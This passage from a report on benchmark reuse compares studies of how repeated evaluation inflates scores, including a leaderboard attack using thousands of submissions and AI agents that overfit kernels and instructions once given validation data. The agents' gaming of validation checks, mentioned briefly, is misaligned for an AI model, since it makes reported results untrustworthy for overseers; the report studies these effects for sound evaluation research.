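| HELM Capabilities | 3.86 | 6.36 | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 7.22 | 10.54 | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 2.00 | 4.62 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 3.48 | 11.93 | 61.2% | 100% |
| Average | 4.14 | 8.36 | 48.5% | 95.2% |

No final router came first on the held-out questions in any trial. Showing category scores made the attack more effective on every benchmark, but it still worked when only the overall score was shown. The attack took 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks, far more than an ordinary project would make.

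### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once, so none of them can isolate a single cause.

| Study | Size of the reused test | Attempts per search | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fregonara and colleagues | Part of 2,767 to 60,000 examples | 30 | None until the end |
| Bertran and colleagues, ordinary runs | 5,000 to 50,000 items on seven tasks | Up to several hundred | Full score or one bit |
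| Gallego | About three settings | 10 to 15 | Speed on every setting |
| Allouah and Duchi | Part of four public benchmarks | 2,048 or 32,768 | New records, with or without category scores |

Test size explains much of the difference in inflation between datasets. In the study by Fregonara and colleagues, inflation was highest on the smallest dataset, RTE, at 1.8 points, and lowest on the largest, CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has 22 times as many examples as RTE, so if the test set was the same share of each dataset, the square-root rule predicts inflation of about 0.4 points on CIFAR-10. The models were also right about 94% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 68% on RTE, which halves the standard deviation of a single result and lowers the prediction to about 0.2 points, close to the observed 0.1.

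The kernel tests are at the other extreme. Gallego calculates that after ten rounds of one-bit feedback on three settings, the guaranteed margin of error would be wider than the range of possible scores. Reducing it to a tenth of that range would take about 530 settings.

Whether a short strategy is safe from overfitting also depends on how many test items it could exploit. The strategies of Bertran's agents fitted into 32 tokens, too few to describe thousands of validation items. But some of the overfitted kernels were just as simple. In one task, a single check for the value 2 identified every measured setting.

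Mania and colleagues also proved in 2019 that reused tests stay accurate for longer when the competing models make similar predictions. In the example of 20 equally good instructions, the best score would be inflated by 3.3 points if any two versions gave different results on 32% of the prompts, as unrelated versions with a 20% failure rate would. The inflation would be 1.9 points if they differed on 10% of the prompts, and 0.8 points if they differed on 2%. Allouah and Duchi removed much of the protection that similarity provides by choosing pairs of models with complementary errors.

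The evidence for coarse feedback is mixed. Allouah and Duchi tried releasing a result only if it beat earlier ones by more than half a point. On HELM Capabilities, this cut the share of false winners from 56% to 8.4% when the leaderboard showed just the overall score, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% when it showed category scores.

The strength of optimisation is the hardest factor to separate from the others. Gallego found overfitting after at most 15 rounds, while Bertran's agents made hundreds of attempts with little overfitting, so the number of attempts alone is a poor predictor of overfitting. Bertran's stress test made the instructions more aggressive and also gave the agents access to the validation data. Access probably mattered more, because every overfitting method the agents found depended on it.

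### Evidence from tests of behaviour

None of these studies measures how a chatbot's failure rate changes when a developer reuses the same behaviour test. The closest is Bertran's preference task, which measured how well a model predicted people's judgements of helpful and harmless answers, not how a chatbot behaved.

Some of the protections may be weaker for behaviour tests. These tests often have only a few hundred prompts, and developers often see results by category. A developer can also read the failed conversations and add special cases to the chatbot's instructions, much as the models added special cases to their kernels. But successive versions of a chatbot probably behave similarly on most prompts, which should reduce the inflation.

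Comparisons of old and new safety prompts do not establish how much overfitting occurs. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) updated the prompts of a 2024 safety benchmark and scored models on both sets with the same judge. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores on both, and Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on the new prompts. Most other models did worse, which may only mean that the new prompts are harder. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that one safety filter's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones, but the new prompts also differed in style.

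A better comparison would write new prompts by the original procedure, as Recht and colleagues did. It would also include models released before the original test, because they could not have adapted to it. If the older models lost as much accuracy on the new prompts as the newer ones, the new prompts would probably be harder. If only the newer models did worse, the likely cause would be adaptation to the old prompts or training on published copies of them.
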